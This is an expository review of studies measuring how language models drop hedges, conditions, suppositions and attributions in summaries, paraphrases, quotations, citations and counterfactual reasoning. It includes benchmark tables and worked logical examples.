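A condition can appear several paragraphs away from the claim that depends on it. In *KEEP-Bench*, Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep such conditions when they shorten a text. They wrote 1,364 texts with invented names, each containing the facts needed to answer a question. One of these facts was true only under a stated condition, and a separate paragraph explained that it was not true otherwise. The models cut each text from about 2,500 tokens to roughly 100, with instructions to keep necessary qualifiers.

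Gemma 4 31B kept all the facts and the condition in 71.2 percent of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 70.0 percent and GPT-5.4-mini in 37.0 percent. These figures do not measure how often the models kept the condition alone, because a missing fact also counted as a failure. Across the whole benchmark, the models were less likely to keep related pieces of information together when they were far apart in the text, and more likely to keep material near the start. If the same is true of arguments, summaries of refutations may be especially likely to keep the opening supposition but lose its rejection, which may not come until the end.

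Hedges usually appear next to the claims they qualify, but a summary may still drop them. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the same doubt either in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)", or in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed eight notes at a time into 25 or 12 words. Haiku kept 30.3 percent of the labelled doubts and 14.4 percent of the bracketed ones, while Sonnet kept 56.1 and 40.8 percent, respectively.

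Making the bracketed remark longer did not help, so the models were not simply cutting the shortest remarks. Kwon suggests that they treat a doubt in ordinary prose as phrasing and a labelled doubt as content. Most summaries can be longer than these, so models probably lose fewer hedges in ordinary use.

Whether a hedge survives summarization may also depend on its kind. According to *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos contained fewer conversational hedges and more formal ones than the transcripts did, though the increase in formal hedges was smaller than the decrease in conversational ones.

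### How often rewriting changes an author's certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured what they call certainty distortion. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, the change between the original and the rewritten version is

δ = c(rewritten) − c(original),

and certainty distortion is the share of examples in which δ is not zero. A change in either direction counts.

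Five models paraphrased 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which sounded uncertain. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of The New York Times and the X-ray findings in simpler language.

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the two versions without being told which was the original. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted the pair as a tie if it chose a different version each time. To check the judge, they had 129 people rate 240 pairs. The judge's agreement with the average human rating was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.34.

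The judge was therefore at least as reliable as one person, but it produced some false positives. In a preliminary check on 100 pairs written to be equally certain, a version of the judge found a difference in 13 and rated the rewrite as more certain in nine of those.

| Certainty distortion | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
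| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these changes were slight. When the researchers counted only pairs in which one version was clearly more certain, distortion in the news versions fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent.

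Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. With the scientific sentences, Claude, Gemini and Qwen strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, while GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both about equally often. With the X-ray sentences, only Llama weakened more claims than it strengthened.

Larger models still distorted certainty. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted the certainty of 55.7 percent of claims, compared with 74.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4-nano, at 46.1 percent. It strengthened only 15.1 percent of the claims, so it must have weakened about 31 percent. Weakening also counts as unfaithful under the grading rules in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which require a summary to keep a claim's original strength even when the claim is false.

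Moderate positions may be particularly hard to preserve. *Stance Drift* (2026) measured how often nine models preserved a stance on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. None preserved more than 70 percent of stances overall. GPT-5.4 preserved "agree" 14.7 percent of the time and "disagree" 13.6 percent, both below the 20 percent expected from random choice.

### What makes the claims stronger?

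Cutting words only partly explains why models' versions sound more certain than the originals. Belem and colleagues found that shorter versions were more likely to sound more certain, as would happen if models delete hedges. But several models also strengthened about half of the claims in news versions that were within one word of the original's length. Some of this came from verb choice, such as using "discovered" in place of a more cautious verb.

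Built-in knowledge does not seem to explain the tilt either. The researchers found almost no correlation between how far the models agreed with a scientific claim and whether they strengthened it. In Basmov and colleagues' reading tests, by contrast, models more often ignored "might" and "if" when a claim matched their built-in knowledge. Those tests used simple facts, whereas a model may lean only weakly for or against a specialized research finding.

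Small changes can add up when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. With the scientific sentences, most of the distortion appeared in the first round. With the X-ray sentences, the models kept making claims more certain in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20 percent of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word as the scientific ones, so the models had more of them to remove.

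Better instructions reduced distortion but left much of it in place. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning and the degree of certainty, and not to hallucinate, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent in news versions. The instruction about certainty made strengthening and weakening about equally common, so the remaining errors roughly cancelled out on average, even though each one misrepresented a claim.

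All these figures come from rewriting single sentences. In another test, the models paraphrased 500 whole abstracts and summarized each in one sentence. Certainty changed in 15.0 to 24.8 percent of the claims the judge could match, depending on the model, and it rose 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as it fell. This is the strongest bias toward greater certainty in the study, but the researchers had not checked this version of the judge against human ratings.

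### Broader claims than the original made

A summary can keep an author's level of certainty and still apply the claim to more people or situations than the author did. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals.

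The coders classified a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category without a word such as "many" ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. In an example from Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective". Because the coders looked for specific features of wording, they agreed with one another far more than people do when judging certainty.

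The table gives the number of generalized conclusions in summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one. The "accuracy" request included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | "Accuracy" request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
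| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models overgeneralized and that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. But ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, produced 41 generalized conclusions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed only two, which is unlikely to be chance.

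Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalize conclusions. Across all the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The request also did not mention tense or whom a finding applies to, which could explain why it failed to help but not why it made most models worse.

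The two studies found opposite effects of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word, than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 percent. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a low temperature may preserve one kind of qualification and not another.

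### When is it fair to generalize?

Generalizing is sometimes justified. Scientists study samples to learn about other cases, and a patient wants to know whether a treatment works now, not just whether it worked in a past trial. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, and they did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims. They argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get the conclusions in that text.

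Even by this standard, some of their examples are debatable. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for preventing further heart disease, which was already close to a recommendation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". Llama 3.3 70B made a clearer error about the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original conclusion was that weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", although that conclusion did not mention safety.

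The ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates. Results from Belem and colleagues suggest that newer models still alter qualifications, but those results concern the certainty of a claim, not how widely it applies.

### How people and models read general claims

A broad claim misleads readers only if they interpret it broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine had a general version ("statins reduce the risk..."), a past-tense version and a version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

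On average, participants thought the general versions applied more widely than the past-tense ones, by 0.36 points, but found them slightly less credible. The table shows how ratings of the general versions differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
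| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce the risk" and expect readers to infer limits that laypeople do not infer. The models interpreted such claims even more broadly than laypeople did. The past tense also narrowed the models' interpretations less than it narrowed laypeople's, which might make the models more likely to replace it with the present tense.

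Peters and colleagues also asked people and language models how best to report a statistically significant result. Of the human participants, 64 percent preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6 percent preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52 percent of the time, and one of its answers included the explanation that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek usually chose "This study suggests", as most participants did. But the DeepSeek model in the 2025 study often generalized, so this preference does not guarantee cautious summaries.

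### How often people exaggerate

People who write about science also inflate its findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this happens to around 30 percent of findings as they pass through the media. They also applied their own judge to published news versions of their scientific sentences and found that certainty had risen or fallen in 23.9 percent, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent of the models' news versions. The comparison is rough, because the journalists were writing whole articles and may have had other information. Models also vary widely. When rewriting claims as news, Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened 49.6 percent of them, while GPT-5.4 strengthened about 15 percent, half the estimate for people.

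Peters and Chin-Yee made a closer comparison, using 100 clinical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion compared with the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles. But the experts were writing for other experts and had less reason to exaggerate than a university press office. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also found that human summaries were more faithful than model summaries in several subject areas.

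### When the missing word is "suppose"

Dropping "may" from a summary makes the author sound too sure of a claim they consider possible, while dropping "suppose" can reverse the author's position. Both errors can come from deleting a few words, but a model that avoids one may still make the other. A supposition often governs several sentences, so the model has to keep track of it for longer. The author may also explicitly reject the supposition later, which gives the model more evidence that it was only assumed.

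A test of certainty could miss the second error. The judge used by Belem and colleagues compares how confidently two texts state their main finding. A summary of the proof that there is no largest prime could state that conclusion with complete confidence and still credit the mathematician with a false formula for producing primes.

In one of their examples, the original sentence began with an assumption, "If a birth is a positive life event", and said that the happiness from having a child may be strongest the first time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite began its paraphrase "Considering birth as a positive life event" and replaced "may be" with "is". Besides making the claim more certain, the paraphrase makes an endorsement error, because it presents the assumption as something the authors accept.

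Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) studied whole arguments in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. They had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku summarize two European Parliament debates. They mapped which statements supported or opposed each proposal in both the transcripts and the summaries, then scored each proposal from 0 (opposed) to 1 (supported), with 0.5 for an even balance.

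The summaries often made disputed proposals look popular. In a sample of seven proposals from one debate, scores based on the transcript ranged from 0.47 to 0.60. Scores based on Haiku's summary ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, and those based on Sonnet's from 0.52 to 0.90. One proposal called for continuing a programme to improve regulation. Haiku's summary kept three statements for it and one against, which raised its score from 0.47 to 0.89. Sonnet's summary kept more of the opposition, and the proposal scored 0.54.

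The scoring method accounts for some of the change. In the simplest case, n statements on one side have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two sides. A proposal with 20 statements for it and 10 against then scores about 0.55. A summary that kept six for and three against would score about 0.62, even though the ratio is the same. That is too small an increase to explain a rise to 0.89. A more serious problem is that Claude Haiku also drew the maps, and its classifications of how statements relate matched human ones only 68 percent of the time.

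The quoted summaries still named many of the speakers, so readers could often tell who held which view even where the balance was wrong. The same kind of omission could cause an endorsement error in a summary of a single-author essay. If the summary kept an opponent's case but dropped the opponent's name and the author's reply, readers would mistake the rejected view for the author's own.

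## Quotation and attribution

A quotation can misrepresent an author's position in at least four ways, although quoting should be safer than summarizing, which can lose the position in the rewording. Each example below misreports the wage-subsidy argument, whose author concludes that the subsidies do not raise employment.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented words | The author calls wage subsidies "a proven success". |
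| Real words given to the wrong person | Defenders of the subsidies admit that "the subsidies do not raise employment". |
| Real words without their frame | The author writes that "wage subsidies raise employment". |
| An opinion restated as fact | Wage subsidies do not raise employment. |

Anyone with the original can catch invented words by searching for them, and a wrong speaker by checking who is speaking. It is harder to catch an accurate quotation that omits the words marking a claim as an assumption. For example, "wage subsidies raise employment" appears word for word in the original, but it follows "Suppose", and the author rejects the claim two sentences later. Quoting it without "Suppose" wrongly suggests that the author endorses it.

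Quoting the full sentence helps only partly. "Suppose wage subsidies raise employment, as their defenders say" shows that the author is supposing the claim, but not that the author rejects it.

Restating an opinion as fact leaves out its author, so readers can't tell that anyone had to argue for the claim. If the sentence includes a link, they may also assume that whoever published the linked page endorses the claim.

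### Matching the words

Some researchers check quotations by comparing strings of characters. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), which concerns small models that answer from passages supplied to them, scores a quotation against each whole passage by

similarity = 2M / T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. A score of at least 0.8 counts as "exact", and a score below 0.5 counts as "inaccurate".

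If the passage is the wage-subsidy argument, the quotation "wage subsidies raise employment" scores about 0.3 because it is much shorter than the passage, so it counts as inaccurate even though every letter is right. A copy of the whole argument that drops the last "not", ending "the subsidies do raise employment", scores 0.99 and counts as exact.

Searching the passage for the exact string would correct both results by rejecting the copy that omits "not" and accepting the short quotation. But the short quotation presents a supposition as the author's view, so this more accurate string test would miss the endorsement error.

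### Opinions that become statements

Reporters often search large collections of documents to find out who claimed what. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) used this kind of work to test ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers) and asked each tool five questions, from very broad to very specific. Each tool answered every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, which gave 40 responses in total.

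One of the researchers read the responses sentence by sentence and found hallucinations, meaning plausible statements without support in the documents, in 12 of them. These were six of Gemini's 15 responses, four of ChatGPT's 10 and two of NotebookLM's 15. (The paper's results section swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but its other figures fit the version given here.)

A few responses contained fabricated quotations, but most of the errors concerned interpretation. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" with no basis in the text. They also turned claims that the documents attributed to particular people into general statements. One response presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok, and another repeated concerns that a news article had quoted from a source without attributing them. Some responses used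 phrases like "is seen as" without identifying who held the view.

The study shows that this happens but not how often. It covers one topic and few responses, and since only one person coded them, nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. Hagar and colleagues also did not count the lost attributions separately. The hallucination categories they borrowed from earlier work had no place for such errors, so most ended up under "miscellaneous".

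They recommend tools that cite their sources, partly because NotebookLM made fewer errors than the other two tools. This is weak evidence, because if all three were equally reliable, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

### The broadcasters' study

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, ran a much larger test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They evaluated over 3,000 responses in 14 languages. The figures below come from the 2,709 responses to a shared set of 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

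| Type of problem | Responses with a significant problem | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 45% | 26% and 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Accuracy of direct quotations (1,053 responses that contained any) | 12% | 2% and 25% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 6% | 1% and 17% |

The sourcing figure covers much more than misattribution, because it includes responses that gave no sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its responses, and 42 percent of its responses had no link to a specific page. The other three assistants had sourcing problems in 15 to 24 percent of theirs.

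The quotation figure includes invented words, altered words and quotations attributed to the wrong speaker. Gemini wrote that Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, but its source did not contain those words. Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" when she had said "savage pay cuts", which barely changes her position.

Perplexity made a more damaging change to a statement by the European Parliament, which had said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity wrote that the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a principle into a judgment about Türkiye, and it left out the Parliament's name. ChatGPT attributed the words "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly attributed them to the Ukrainian minister Yulia Svyrydenko, who was describing a minerals deal.

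The journalists checked whether each quotation's words and speaker matched the source. They did not separately check whether it kept the context showing how the speaker meant the words, so the 12 percent could leave out exact quotations of things the speaker had only supposed.

They did ask whether each response made clear what was opinion and whose it was. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. This was the opinion of the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, taken from an interview that Copilot used as its source. Copilot also repeated the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs without mentioning that several economists had disputed it. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical column without saying that it was satire.

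The 6 percent rate probably understates the problem for disputed subjects, because the shared questions also included how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, which gives an assistant little chance to confuse opinion with fact.

### Blaming the messenger

Some responses made a clear endorsement error by crediting a news organization with an opinion it had only reported. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics. Copilot attributed a conclusion about climate change and the Los Angeles fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, but the conclusion came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

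Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

The test may have encouraged some of this, because the journalists began their questions with an instruction to use their organization's sources where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have followed the instruction only superficially, naming the broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. Users who don't ask for a particular source may see fewer false attributions of this kind.

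Among the responses that the BBC evaluated, the share with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12 percent in December 2024 to 3 percent about six months later. The samples were small (362 and 237 responses) and the methods differed slightly. But the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made improvement harder to find. Nieman Lab reports that in the first round, 13 percent of the quotations taken from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. That figure counts individual quotations, so it can't be compared with the later figure of 12 percent of responses.

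All of these assistants are now out of date. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's July 2026 call for stricter rules for AI companies, still relies on the figures from October 2025.

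### Does the source support the claim?

Researchers who study citations use "quotation" more loosely. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, define a quotation error as a reference that does not support the claim it accompanies, whether or not the writer copied any words. They found 46 studies of such errors, covering 32,000 quotations and references.

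People often make errors when they quote or cite sources. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), a review of 28 studies, estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations in medical journals contained an error and 11.9 percent contained a major one. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of other fields. One found that 81.2 percent of 3,347 citations in psychology journals were accurate, and the other found that a quarter of 250 citations in journals such as *Nature* and *Science* were wrong.

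How accurate language models' citations appear depends heavily on what researchers check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports with links. A model judge decided whether each linked page matched the claim's topic and, separately, whether it supported the claim's facts. GPT-5.4's links were on topic 93.7 percent of the time but supported the claim 47.7 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 95.7 and 76.8 percent.

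Citations got worse when models were allowed to do more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent. At least 95 percent of the links stayed on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the linked pages would not notice the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of supported claims fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent.

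Other researchers report higher accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 78 percent of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94 percent of those from Claude with search supported the claim. The paper also reports that models make up 3 to 13 percent of links, which is a separate problem from citing real pages that do not support the claim.

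Requiring exact quotations makes claims easier to check, but a quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation from clinical guidelines to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached one to 98.0 percent of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for GPT-5.4.

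Most of the details missing from Claude's quotations were in the guideline sections it had read. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search those sections, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1 percent. For example, Claude advised a patient to start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but its quotation supported only the aspirin, not the start date. Of the 401 claims that Claude's quotations did not fully support, 40 made a stronger recommendation than the quotation did, such as "must" in place of "should", and nine applied the advice to too many people.

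### Topic, facts and stance

None of these citation checks scores separately whether the source's author endorses the claim. Suppose a model writes "Wage subsidies raise employment", cites the wage-subsidy argument, and quotes the four matching words from it. The checks would treat this citation differently:

| Check | What the judge compares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues' topic check | The claim and the linked page | Pass |
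| Onweller and colleagues' fact check | The claim and the linked page | Fail, if the judge notices that the author rejects the claim |
| Huang and colleagues' citation labels | The citing sentence and the source's abstract, with or without text from the body | "Contradict", if the text includes the conclusion |
| Zhang and colleagues' quotation check | The question, the claim and the quotation | Pass |

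A fact check can therefore catch an endorsement error, but its score doesn't distinguish that error from other kinds. Onweller and colleagues give the same zero to a reversed position, a wrong date and a fact the page never mentions. Huang and colleagues use only the labels "support", "contradict" and "null". In one of their two datasets, they also count partly supported citations as contradictions, so a slight overstatement gets the same label as a complete reversal.

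Zhang and colleagues check quotations most closely, but their judge sees only the quoted words from the source. This probably does little harm with clinical guidelines, which mostly state recommendations that their authors endorse. When the source is an argument, however, a model can exactly quote a claim by the author's opponent and pass every stage. Showing the judge the full sentence would reveal the word "Suppose", but the judge would have to read to the end of the argument to learn that the author rejects the claim.

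## Extending an argument under its assumptions

A summary or quotation only has to preserve an author's position, but when people ask a language model what else follows from an argument, its answer contains claims the author never wrote. A faithful extension distinguishes claims that follow from what the author endorses, claims that hold only under a supposition, and claims that may come from the model's built-in knowledge.

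### A worked example

To reason under a supposition, one takes it up, uses only the supposition and what the author already accepts, notes which claims depend on it, and discharges it at the end. Imagine that a user asks what the wage-subsidy argument implies about a government ministry, which the argument does not mention. A careful answer could use two suppositions, A and B:

| Line | Claim | Where it comes from | Suppositions in force |
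|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the subsidies raise employment, regions that ended them lost jobs | The author asserts it | None |
| 2 | Those regions did not lose jobs | The author asserts it | None |
| 3 | The ministry claims that the subsidies raise employment | Supposition A | A |
| 4 | Everything the ministry claims is true | Supposition B | A, B |
| 5 | The subsidies raise employment | Lines 3 and 4 | A, B |
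| 6 | Regions that ended the subsidies lost jobs | Lines 1 and 5 | A, B |
| 7 | Contradiction | Lines 2 and 6 | A, B |
| 8 | Not everything the ministry claims is true | Discharges B | A |
| 9 | If the ministry claims that the subsidies raise employment, not everything it claims is true | Discharges A | None |

Only lines 1, 2 and 9 hold without a supposition. The author never wrote line 9 but cannot consistently reject it while accepting lines 1 and 2. Line 8 is not yet safe to report, because nobody has established that the ministry claims anything about subsidies.

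Strictly speaking, lines 1 and 2 are assumptions too. In *Natural Deduction systems for some weak Subintuitionistic Logics* (2024), as in logic generally, an assumption stays open until a step discharges it, and no step here discharges these two. The last column omits them because the author endorses them. A reader who doubts line 2 can still doubt line 9.

A model can make two opposite mistakes here. One is to keep using a supposition as if it were a fact, for example by writing two paragraphs later that regions which ended the subsidies lost jobs. The automated prover in *Generative Logic* (2025) can't make this mistake, because it removes everything it derived under a supposition once it has passed the result to the surrounding proof. A language model has no such step, so line 6 stays in the text it has written and can influence every later sentence.

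The model may also replace the supposition with what it learned in training, without saying so. If it learned that wage subsidies probably do little for employment, it may write at line 5 that the subsidies probably have no effect. It then never reaches the contradiction, and the user gets the model's opinion of subsidies instead of a consequence of the argument.

### Combining a supposition with known facts

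Most extensions also need facts that neither the author nor the supposition supplies. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris. Readers normally keep the facts that the supposition doesn't change, but logic alone doesn't require this, since one could also argue that the tower would never have been built if Paris were in Italy.

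The researchers told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assume that one event causes another and then asked a yes-or-no question about causes. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Relation to built-in knowledge | Premise | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% or more |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
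| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Irrelevant to the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, even older models could usually draw a one-step conclusion from a false assumption. The difficulty here seems to come from combining a false premise with a second link recalled from memory. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step did not solve it.

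Some of the failures may come from flaws in the test. The direct prompt invited models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which could easily have encouraged them to bring in real facts about rain. The answer to the cactus question is also debatable, because a desert that spreads through heavy rain might be too wet for cacti.

### Why fine-tuning did not fix it

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 examples with worked explanations. Accuracy rose to about 90 percent when the premise added information, but barely improved when the premise contradicted the model's built-in knowledge.

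To find out why, they trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. Each fact linked two entities, as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" does, and the models learned to combine two links into conclusions they had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on equal numbers of three kinds of question. In everyday terms, they resembled these:

- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
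- If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?
- If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?

The models soon learned to repeat the place named in the premise. This gives the right answer to the question about Italy but wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Canada. Even with longer training, they never learned to ignore irrelevant premises reliably, although a third of the examples had one. The same models quickly learned to write out the steps behind ordinary factual questions with 100 percent accuracy, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the problem.

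Mixing the hypothetical questions into the original training worked much better. Accuracy approached 100 percent even on the kind of question the models found hardest, and they learned faster when a special marker came before each hypothetical. The marker works like the word "suppose", so a model may learn to handle suppositions more easily if its training data labels them from the start.

The small models applied the premise everywhere, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 tended to ignore it. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models behave differently because developers train them to be factually accurate. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not test whether models drop the premise once the argument is over, since every question ends with the premise still in force. A model could answer all of them correctly and still go on to claim that Paris is in Italy.

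### Proofs with nothing but letters

If a proof uses letters in place of real-world claims, its suppositions cannot conflict with what a model already knows. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write such proofs in a small formal language explained in the prompt. In this language, the word "assume" introduces a supposition that holds only inside a pair of curly brackets.

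The simplest writing task had 400 problems. Half had no premises, so the model had to prove an "if" statement, which normally means discharging a supposition. The researchers scored every proof with both a strict checker and a lenient one that repaired slips such as a missing bracket or "B and A" in place of "A and B".

| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
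| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

On average, the lenient checker added 19 points. For one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a sound plan in English, with one supposition nested inside another, but its formal proof failed because it grouped a series of "and"s differently from how the formal language does.

The lenient checker still rejected real logical errors, including steps that used a claim that was neither a premise, nor a supposition in force, nor an earlier result still in scope. Using line 6 of the worked example after line 8 would be one such error. Using a claim the model had made up would be another, so the category does not isolate failures to discharge a supposition.

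GPT-5, which was tested on both tasks, proved 92 percent of the letter problems by the lenient standard but did about as well as guessing when a premise contradicted facts it had learned in training. The tasks differ in many ways, but this suggests that overriding learned facts was harder for it than keeping track of scope. The length of a proof also matters. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote a faulty step in a proof and then rejected the same step when shown it alone.

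### Suppositions in models' own reasoning

Models also make suppositions without being asked while they work on a problem. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 pieces of written reasoning by five models on competition mathematics, science questions and debate topics. They used language models to label each step and the links between steps. A step counted as an assumption if the model marked a premise as not necessarily true and later steps depended on it.

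They found 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 patterns of trying one case at a time, in which one assumption led to another. Together these covered 41.9 percent of all assumption steps. The counts are approximate because identifying both patterns depends on the links between steps, and the automatic labels for those links matched human labels only moderately well (F1 of 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

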